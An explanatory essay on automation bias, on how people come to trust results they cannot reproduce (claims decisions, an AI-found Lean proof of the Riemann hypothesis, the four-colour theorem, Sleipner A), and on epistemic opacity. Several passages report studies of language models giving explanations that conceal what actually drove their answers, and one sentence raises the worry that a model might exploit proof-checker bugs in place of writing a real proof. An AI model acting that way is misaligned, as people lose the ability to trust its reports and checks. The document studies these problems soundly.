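# Automation bias and results that people cannot reproduce by hand

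## Delegating work and remaining responsible for it

Automation bias is the habit of giving a computer's output more weight than the evidence warrants, which leads users to adopt the computer's mistakes. Research on it began with aircraft cockpits, but it is now a concern wherever people sign off on work that software has done. For example, a doctor might adopt a software-generated diagnosis, an official might sign a benefits decision made by software, or a programmer might ship code from a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text or code on request). Many of these people could not reproduce the work by hand, that is, reach the same result by human effort without the system, but they are still responsible for it.

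### The claims assessor

A claims assessor at a home insurer might sign 1,000 decisions a month. For each claim, a system reads the claim form, photographs, invoices, policy and any letters, then proposes to pay, pay part or refuse, with an amount and a two-line reason. She approves or changes the proposal, her name goes on the letter, and she writes the reply if the claimant complains.

She has 1,000 claims to handle in a month of about 160 working hours, so she can spend under ten minutes on each even if she does nothing else. According to International Business Times UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*, AI has cut some insurance tasks from 30–60 minutes to two or three. At the old pace, her claims would take 500 to 1,000 hours, so she could redo at most a third of them.

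If she opens a claim's file, she can read what is in it, and she knows the policy wording well. She may also know from audits that the system gets 2% of decisions wrong, which means about twenty of this month's letters are mistaken, but she does not know which ones. She also does not know which passages in the file led to a given proposal, because the two-line reason may describe the computation faithfully or may only be a plausible account of it. Unless she reads the whole file, she cannot tell whether the system missed something important.

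Real claims departments can look much like this. US health insurers process more than 5 billion payment claims a year. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes reviewers who study the hardest cases, skim the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The software then records a name and a time. Knight writes on behalf of a company that works in the field, and the article does not measure how common this pattern is, but the assessor's monthly workload makes it easy to believe.

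Each letter the assessor signs is a delegated result, meaning an answer, decision or piece of work that a system produces and that a person or organisation adopts and answers for. If she discards a proposal and decides the claim herself, her decision is her own work. If the insurer pays small claims automatically and no assessor sees them, those payments are also delegated results, adopted by the insurer. According to International Business Times UK, industry representatives accept that insurers stay legally responsible whether or not AI took part. The case is harder when an assessor reads the proposal, then works through the claim and reaches the same figure. She may not be able to tell whether she redid the work or talked herself into the proposed answer.

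### Four grounds for accepting a result

Suppose the system proposes £4,150 for a kitchen that a burst pipe flooded. She might accept the figure because she had already worked it out herself. Before looking at the proposal, she read the policy, priced the damage from the invoices, subtracted the excess (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays) and got £4,150. Two separate calculations that agree are strong evidence, though a forged invoice would lead both to the same wrong number.

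A claims handler who delegates the assessment of an insurance claim can check the result without redoing the work. In a few minutes, she can check whether the policy was in force on the day, whether the invoices add up, and whether the address is the insured one. But a check catches only the kind of mistake it is designed to find, and adding up invoices won't show that the damage is older than the policy.

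With 1,000 claims a month, she has to rely mostly on the system's record. If auditors reworked 500 of last year's decisions by hand and found ten wrong, she has good reason to expect the next proposal to be right. But that reason applies equally to every claim, so it doesn't help her tell whether the proposal for the flooded kitchen is one of the wrong ones. It also weakens if the supplier has changed the system since the audit, or if a bad winter brings claims unlike last year's. And a record can only be compiled if somebody has established the right answers. Complaints are a poor substitute for that, because people who are overpaid seldom complain.

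Finally, someone she trusts may vouch for the system, such as her head of claims, the supplier or a regulator. US state regulators are piloting a tool across 12 states to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, and a good result from such an assessment would give her a reason to trust the system. But that reason is second-hand, and only as strong as the voucher's own reasons. If the head of claims relies on the supplier, the supplier relies on having many contented customers, and those customers are assessors like her, then none of them has checked the system.

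Most of her decisions rest on a mixture of these. A colleague could not tell from her signed letter whether she had spent an hour on the claim or approved it with forty others at ten to five.

### Errors of commission and omission

One of the two errors a person can make in adopting a wrong delegated result is an error of commission, which means acting on a system's wrong output. For example, a system proposes refusing an insurance claim because it classes the damage as a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The claims handler signs the refusal, although a plumber's note in the file records that the pipe burst overnight.

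An error of omission occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an insurer's system normally flags any invoice that has appeared in an earlier claim. It fails to flag one, and an employee pays it a second time, although she could have found the earlier claim herself.

The psychologist Linda Skitka, whose research group helped establish these terms, adds a condition to the first of them. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, she says that a person commits such an error by following automated advice instead of verifying it, or despite contrary indications. The condition matters for blame. If the plumber's note never reached the file, the refusal is just as wrong, but it would be odd to call the person who acted on it biased, since she had no evidence against the proposal.

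Some cases fit both descriptions. A system that proposes paying the duplicate invoice has failed to flag a problem and has also given a wrong output. It makes sense to classify these cases by what the system was meant to do. If she approves the payment, her mistake is an omission when the tool only raises alerts and a commission when it proposes decisions.

### From cockpits and control rooms to offices

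This problem arose early in aviation. By 1980, microprocessors could take over many of a flight crew's tasks, and Wiener and Curry (1980) argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a function but whether they should. They also saw benefits in automation, and credited the ground proximity warning system, which became mandatory in the United States in 1974, with a sharp fall in the number of aircraft striking terrain.

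A twin-engined Nord 262 had an automatic device designed to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. As the aircraft was leaving Los Angeles, the device feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air as if the engine had failed, because a hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The right engine was still working. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

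A case from Denver is less clear-cut. The crew of a DC-9 abandoned a take-off because of a false stall warning, although airspeed and attitude looked normal, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The crew acted on a wrong output, but Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice. The pilots had a split second to decide, and ignoring a genuine warning could have been much worse.

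In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published three years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the same difficulty in industrial control rooms. She pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what standard he should use. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

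The claims assessor is slightly better off than a reactor operator because she can stop to think. She could spend an hour on any single claim, but not on all of them. Another of Bainbridge's remarks also applies to her. Managers who wanted operators to stay attentive had them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Accident reports cannot be used to measure how often people go wrong with automation, because they omit flights where the crew caught the fault. Skitka's group therefore turned to experiments in the 1990s. In one, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

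On six events, the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. All but one followed it at least once. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

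Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet Skitka also found that the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was silent or wrong. These were students at a desktop computer, and the losses would matter more if the twelve events were the ones that bring down aircraft.

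The concern later extended to AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries, finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

### What the systems can do in late 2026

Paying attention may not be enough to catch the mistakes of a system like the assessor's. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better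 at Diagnosing* (2026). The cases were simulations without live patients, but on them a generalist who always kept his own answer when the two differed would have done worse than one who always accepted the system's.

The same shift is happening in software and research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person. On its original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities useful for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind these abilities. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable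 Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI still does poorly on long office projects. In a June 2026 test built from thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and data files, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of multi-week projects, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a November test of long professional assignments in which the best model passed 12% and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the famous charts imply.

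These results don't mean the assessor's system is bad. The tests use very large assignments, and the June figure counts only projects that met every criterion, whereas a flooded kitchen is a small job with a short file. The November test didn't include insurance. Insurers report encouraging results. According to PYMNTS, Allianz Partners cut claims processing from days to minutes while people still made the decisions, and a tool at the reinsurer Swiss Re found hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had missed.

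In the office test, weaker models failed visibly, by overlooking files or producing something unusable. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but, as The Decoder notes, missed details that emerge only when someone pieces several sources together. If claims systems improve in the same way, her twenty wrong letters a month might become two, and those two would look just like the other 998. She would have to check about 500 files to find one.

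### Acceptance, scrutiny and accountability

The assessor's case shows why three questions need separate answers: why people accept results they have not checked, how an effortless tool affects the amount of checking, and who is responsible when the result is wrong. Discussions of automation tend to treat them as one question.

If the system decides claims better than she would, accepting its proposals may be entirely reasonable, whatever mix of trust, habit and haste leads her to do it. But the family whose claim it wrongly refused still wants to know why, and citing a 98% success rate would not explain the refusal.

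If the insurer then gives her a button that approves fifty claims at once, she will probably open fewer files, even though the system is no more accurate and her opinion of it has not improved. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

Or suppose she reads every page and still signs a wrong refusal because the plumber's note went missing before the file reached her. She was neither biased nor lazy, but the kitchen is still wet, and someone at the insurer has to explain the refusal and correct it.

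## Redoing, re-running, checking and explaining a result

When a family disputes a refusal, the claims assessor can do four things. She can reproduce the result by hand, working the claim out herself from the file. She can re-run the system on the same file and compare the two outputs. She can check the refusal by testing whether it is right without deciding the claim afresh, for example by looking up the date the policy began. Or she can explain the refusal. Explaining can mean giving the reasons why a result is right or describing how the system arrived at it, and the two are easy to confuse.

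She may be able to redo, re-run, check and explain the result for a short file about a flooded kitchen, so she seldom has to think about how these differ. With other results, she can do only one of the four.

### Results that allow only one of the four

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors took him the Sundays of three years. Anyone with a pencil can check the multiplication in an hour. It would be just as convincing if the factors had come from a program that someone had since deleted, even though nobody could re-run the program or describe how it had found them, and few people would spend three years searching for them again.

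A forecast can be easy to re-run even when it is impossible to check. Suppose an insurer's model gives a certain house a 12% chance of flooding next winter. The insurer can run the model again tonight and get 12% again, but nobody can check the figure before the winter. Even then, if the house stays dry, that is consistent with a 2% chance as well as a 12% chance. To check the figure, the insurer would have to look at many houses with the same forecast and see whether about 12% of them flooded.

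If a scanner counts 40,000 paper ballots, reports 20,143 votes for one candidate and then breaks, officials can still count the ballots by hand. But only another count will show whether 20,143 is exactly right.

Finally, an insurer might use a device that turns electrical noise into random numbers to pick twenty claims a month for audit. A clerk can explain how claim 617 was chosen, but she can't arrive at the same list by hand, a second run would give a different one, and there is no correct list to check it against.

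### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians received a proof that computers could check in minutes but that no person could yet explain in full. It settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis holds, the error is at most of the order of √x times the logarithm of x.

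Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language in which people or programs can write mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then supplied key steps. He conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

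Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program, confirms that every step follows from the axioms. The kernel could have bugs, so programmers have written other versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted the proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib. The communities declared full confidence in the proof.

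Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took only about 28 minutes on a large computer and another took just over three. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but this did not indicate a mistake in the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That would be a weakness if his were the only checks, but he also published the files and commands so that others could repeat the work without it.

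The people who compiled the code were repeating a check on Claude's finished proof. Nobody had to ask Claude for it a second time, so it didn't matter to them whether Claude would find the same argument again.

Several checkers could still share a flaw. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen no model try this unless someone asked it to. His response was con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so doubting the result means doubting something much more basic than one piece of software.

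#### Confirming what the computer proved

However good the checkers are, a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A programmer might mistakenly state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. That statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as well-formed, but no proof of it could pass.

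A formal statement that is true but isn't the intended theorem would be more dangerous, because its proof would pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena Project points out that in roughly 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that the code compiled could easily think so.

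For the Riemann hypothesis, this human task was small. The statement is a single line that uses definitions already in Mathlib. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no finite value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the line excludes that point to be safe. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had by then certified it, after experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. The communities also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was this one.

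With other theorems, the reader has much more to check. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

#### From 17 million lines to an explanation

On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the next day that six kernels had accepted the compact edition. Much of the original had been padding. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge called the code "full of garbage" and said his figure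 of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke.

Someone reading a line a minute for 160 hours a month would need almost 150 years to read the original and about eight months to read the compact edition. But they could read every line without understanding the proof, and Techno-Science (2026) points out that even the shortened code is unlike an argument written for mathematicians to study.

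Mathematicians are now trying to write that argument. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page account with help from several AI models. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. In December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves a crucial bound unproved. AI did much of the work on longer versions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and no independent person has fully reviewed them, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

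Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof does not answer the question "why?" (Quanta Magazine, cited in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He thinks Conrad's view dates from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Throwing this proof away would have helped nobody, and now that it is public, others can work on understanding it.

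Calegari seems right about the release, and Radziwiłł is right about what is missing. Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true and wanted a proof mainly for its ideas. A line of output showing that all the checks passed doesn't contain those ideas.

A large Lean file does not always leave people in this position. According to Anthropic, Claude also wrote 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, but people had proved that theorem decades earlier and could already explain the argument. Anthropic also reports that when Claude raised a bound on the share of zeta zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, two of the company's mathematicians studied the work and wrote a concise note for experts.

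### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

A proof is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for a person to follow every step. The idea became important after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

Appel and Haken began their proof by supposing that some map needs five colours and taking the smallest such map. They listed more than 1,800 arrangements of regions and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if a map that needs five colours contains it, a smaller map also needs five. That contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. People could follow this outline, but a computer had to establish that the arrangements were reducible,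 which took over a thousand hours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Traditionally, a proof convinced mathematicians because they could survey it, but nobody had surveyed all of this one. They accepted the part done by computer because they believed that the machine and its program worked properly, and that belief rested on empirical evidence, like a physicist's trust in an instrument. Tymoczko compared this to a community on Mars whose greatest mathematician, Simon, stops writing out his proofs and only reports that he has verified them. If the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a proof, they have changed their standards, however reliable Simon is. Tymoczko agreed that people had good reasons to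 trust computers, but he thought these differed from the reasons a traditional proof provides.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking it. On his view, a proof is valid or invalid whether or not anyone can survey it, and a computer lets people check longer ones. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and that trusting one's own long multiplication also involves judging how reliably one calculates.

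Later events support the critics on reliability. The mistakes readers found in Appel and Haken's work were in the parts done by hand. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify the proof in the 1990s, they gave up and made their own, which used 633 arrangements and gave the computer more work. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify from start to finish. But Tymoczko was right that something had changed, since half a century later there is still no proof of the theorem that a person can survey.

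*Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes a 1979 remark by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis that, for almost all theorems, nobody has ever carried out the formal deduction. Mathematicians had an explanation that persuaded them and assumed that someone could fill in the formal steps. With Alpöge's Riemann proof, the formal steps came first, and people are still working on the explanation.

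Surveyability also depends on who is reading. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked the Lean community to check a proof he had written because nobody else knew the field well enough to confirm it, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports. Surveyability can also change over time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by 99.6% in five days. Before Alpöge's announcement, profbachman imagined in *The Leiden Declaration* that the shortest proof might be 10 billion lines long. The proof turned out to be far shorter, but logic doesn't guarantee that every truth people care about has a proof they can read.

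### Sleipner A

Engineers have no equivalent of Lean that can certify a design for a whole structure, but they can often do a quicker check with a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger while its builders were lowering it in the water for a test. A wall cracked, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base broke up on the seabed. The loss was about $700 million.

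The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF investigated and found that the pieces were too crude where the base's round cells met, so the analysis underestimated the shear (the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next) in some walls by 47%. The designers therefore made the walls too weak, and the steel reinforcement was also poorly anchored. A more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted that the walls would fail under 62 metres of water, close to the depth of about 65 metres at which they had failed.

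A hand calculation would not have needed any of this detail. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater pushes on each square metre of wall with a force of about 650 kilonewtons. If a strip of wall is one metre high and, to keep the numbers round, four metres long between its supports, the water pushes on it with 4 × 650 = 2,600 kilonewtons. The wall is not moving, so its two ends must carry all of that force, or about 1,300 kilonewtons each.

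An analysis that is 47% too low would put the force at each end at about 690 kilonewtons, or 1,380 in total. It would leave the remaining 1,220 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 125 tonnes, unsupported. The real walls had thickened corners and a slightly different span, which would change these figures somewhat but could not account for nearly half the load.

Engineers still need computers to design platforms, because a back-of-the-envelope calculation can't cover every wall and an engineer has to pick the right one to check. The advantage of such a calculation is that it doesn't depend on how someone divided the structure into pieces. Running the original analysis again would have used the same division and produced the same wrong answer.

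The rebuilding of Sleipner was an unusual test of the older methods. According to Michael Collins and colleagues, structural engineers who studied the failure, the designers of the replacement could not wait for new computer results, so they went back to the techniques of the slide-rule era. They had finished the structural design by the time the results arrived. The new base went into service in 1993.

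### Running a language model twice

An assessor who gives a language model the same claim twice may get approval for payment the first time and a refusal the second, whereas repeating a finite element analysis should give the same numbers.

The usual reason is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "pay" has a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, about three runs in ten will produce a refusal. Each token picked also affects those that follow, so the reasons in the letter will change to suit the decision.

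Operators can switch sampling off and always take the most probable token, but the answer may still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. A company that runs a model usually processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, so whether the assessor's system pays for a kitchen could depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

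Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). With sampling off, they asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

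The model itself may also change. In March 2023 and again in June, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, although the product's name stayed the same. Companies also withdraw old models. If a family complains fourteen months after a refusal and the supplier has since retired the model, the assessor can't re-run the decision even if she has kept the whole file.

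Even Lean's output can change between versions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an unchanged one-line proof for which one release of Lean lists two axioms and the next lists three. The theorem means the same and is still proved, but someone who compared only the two printouts might think something had gone wrong.

If two runs disagree about a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement shows only that the system is consistent. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will do so every morning. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum (2026), one user described how Google's Gemini repeatedly produced the false claim that a certain conversation existed on the site. He expected a new chat to produce a different invention, but it produced the same one.

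Agreement between repeated runs can still be useful. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google found in 2022 that having a model solve a maths problem many times, with varied reasoning, and taking the most common answer can raise accuracy sharply, by about 18 percentage points on one set of school problems. This works when the model's wrong answers vary and its right answers agree. It does not help with a mistake the model makes every time, such as misreading an insurer's exclusion for slow leaks, and such a mistake would affect every family with the same kind of damage.

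### A model's account of its own reasoning

If the assessor learns little from re-running the system, she might ask it to explain its answer. Modern models readily produce a page of reasoning before an answer, or a justification afterwards. This text, like the two-line reason that comes with each proposal, may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, so their accuracy fell. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models gave plausible arguments about the content of the question, and changed those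 arguments to support whichever answer was labelled (A).

Researchers at Anthropic found a more innocent example in 2025, when they traced the computation inside a small Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which also gives 95 but was not the method it had used.

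These were older models, and the reasoning a model writes before answering can help produce the answer, since later tokens depend on it. But in some cases there may be little reasoning to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The assessor should therefore treat the two-line reason on her screen as an argument, not a history of how the system decided. If the reason is that the damage happened before the policy began, she can look up both dates, and it doesn't matter whether the system used them. Similarly, mathematicians checking the Riemann proof do not need the Lean code to record how Claude thought of the argument, because each step is valid or invalid on its own. But a family who suspects the insurer refused them because of their postcode is asking about the history. A valid argument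 about dates can't rule that out, because the system might have paid a family with the same dates but a different postcode.

### What people lose when they cannot redo the work

People may still be able to check a result very well when nobody can reproduce it by hand, as with the Riemann proof. Most obviously, they lose an independent way of reaching the answer. When the assessor prices a kitchen herself, she also makes mistakes, but probably not the same ones as the system. She might add up a column wrongly, while the system might overlook a plumber's note. A second run of the same system lacks this advantage. Another supplier's system could provide it, as long as the two don't tend to fail on the same claims.

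She may also lose her sense of how large the answer ought to be. An assessor who has priced a few hundred kitchens will question a £41,500 proposal for a few cupboards and a floor before she has worked out where the extra nought came from. This check takes almost no time, but it relies on the many slow calculations she has done before. The designers of Sleipner A had more precise numbers than any earlier generation of engineers, but the platform would have been saved by someone who looked at the force on that wall and thought it was far too small.

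Understanding is harder to replace. An assessor who works through a claim learns which facts the decision depends on. She knows that the refused claim would be payable if the pipe had burst overnight, so when the family mentions a plumber, she knows what to ask next. Working by hand does not always bring this understanding. A clerk who multiplied Cole's factors would not learn why the number has those two factors and no others, and someone who worked through all 633 map arrangements with a pencil might still not understand why four colours are enough. But a person who has only the result has to go back to the system whenever a fact changes, and cannot tell which changes matter.

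## Whether it can be reasonable to accept a result nobody can redo

The claims assessor gives something up when she signs a decision she did not work out, but that alone doesn't make it wrong to sign. Someone who thinks it is wrong could argue as follows:

1. Whoever signs for a result needs good reason to believe it.
2. Nobody has good reason to believe a result unless they can redo it or check it.
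3. Some systems produce results that nobody can redo or check.
4. So nobody should sign for the results of those systems.

The three premises together imply the conclusion, so anyone who wants to keep signing has to reject or amend at least one of them.

### What a signer needs

By signing the letter, the assessor vouches for what it says, because the family will take it as the insurer's considered decision and may borrow money based on it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who answer for a computer's results must assess whether the system deserves their trust rather than assume the results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

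Still, an insurer can have good reason to pay a claim without having good reason to believe it is valid. Suppose reading a £60 claim takes £25 worth of an assessor's time, and one in three such claims is invalid. If the insurer pays them all unread, it loses an average of £20 a claim, which is less than the cost of reading it. But a 98% chance of being right may be too low to justify a refusal that leaves a family without a kitchen, since the family would bear the cost of a mistake and the insurer would keep the money. The first premise is true if "good reason to believe it" is changed to "good enough reason to adopt it, given what a mistake would cost and who would pay".

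### Epistemic opacity

The premise that nobody can redo or check some results confuses following a process with testing its result. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, introduced the term "epistemically opaque" for processes that a person cannot fully follow. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the steps that matter to its result.

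Opacity can be temporary. If the assessor doesn't know how the insurer works out the depreciation on a carpet, a colleague can show her. A process is essentially opaque to her if she could never know all the steps, given the limits of a human mind. A computer can perform a billion steps in a second, and someone reading one step a second would need almost 32 years to read them all. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

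Which steps matter depends on what the person already knows. The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, point out that someone who understands a computer's basic circuits can treat a circuit's output as a single step. To that person, a program that only prints "hello world" is not opaque. Durán and Formanek restate the definition of opacity in terms of whether a person can access and survey every step of the justification. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers both definitions too narrow.

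On any of these definitions, a process can be opaque while its result is easy to test. People can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it. The assessor's system is essentially opaque to her, but she can still redo any one of its decisions by hand. The third premise is therefore true of fewer systems than the term "black box" suggests. It holds when people have to act on a forecast before the outcome is known, as with a simulation of an epidemic that hasn't started. It also holds in practice for most of what a person with a heavy workload signs.

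### Relying on other people's work

If the second premise were true, most of what anybody believes would be unreasonable. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed some of his own beliefs for which he had no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

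Hardwig thought such beliefs could still be rational. A driver who asks a garage attendant to check her oil has good reason to believe the level is fine, although only the attendant has seen the dipstick, because she has grounds to think that he looked and knows how to read it. A patient can rely on a cardiologist in the same way, even if she could not understand the evidence herself. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who always did so would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

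Scientists depend on each other just as heavily. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through the photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 involving charmed particles. Hardwig noted that many contributors to such a paper would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. If the second premise were true, they would have no good reason to believe their own paper.

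Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the assumption that people who rely on experts have no evidence, and argues that dropping it keeps Hardwig's point about dependence but avoids the paradox. On either account, the driver has good reason to believe her oil is fine.

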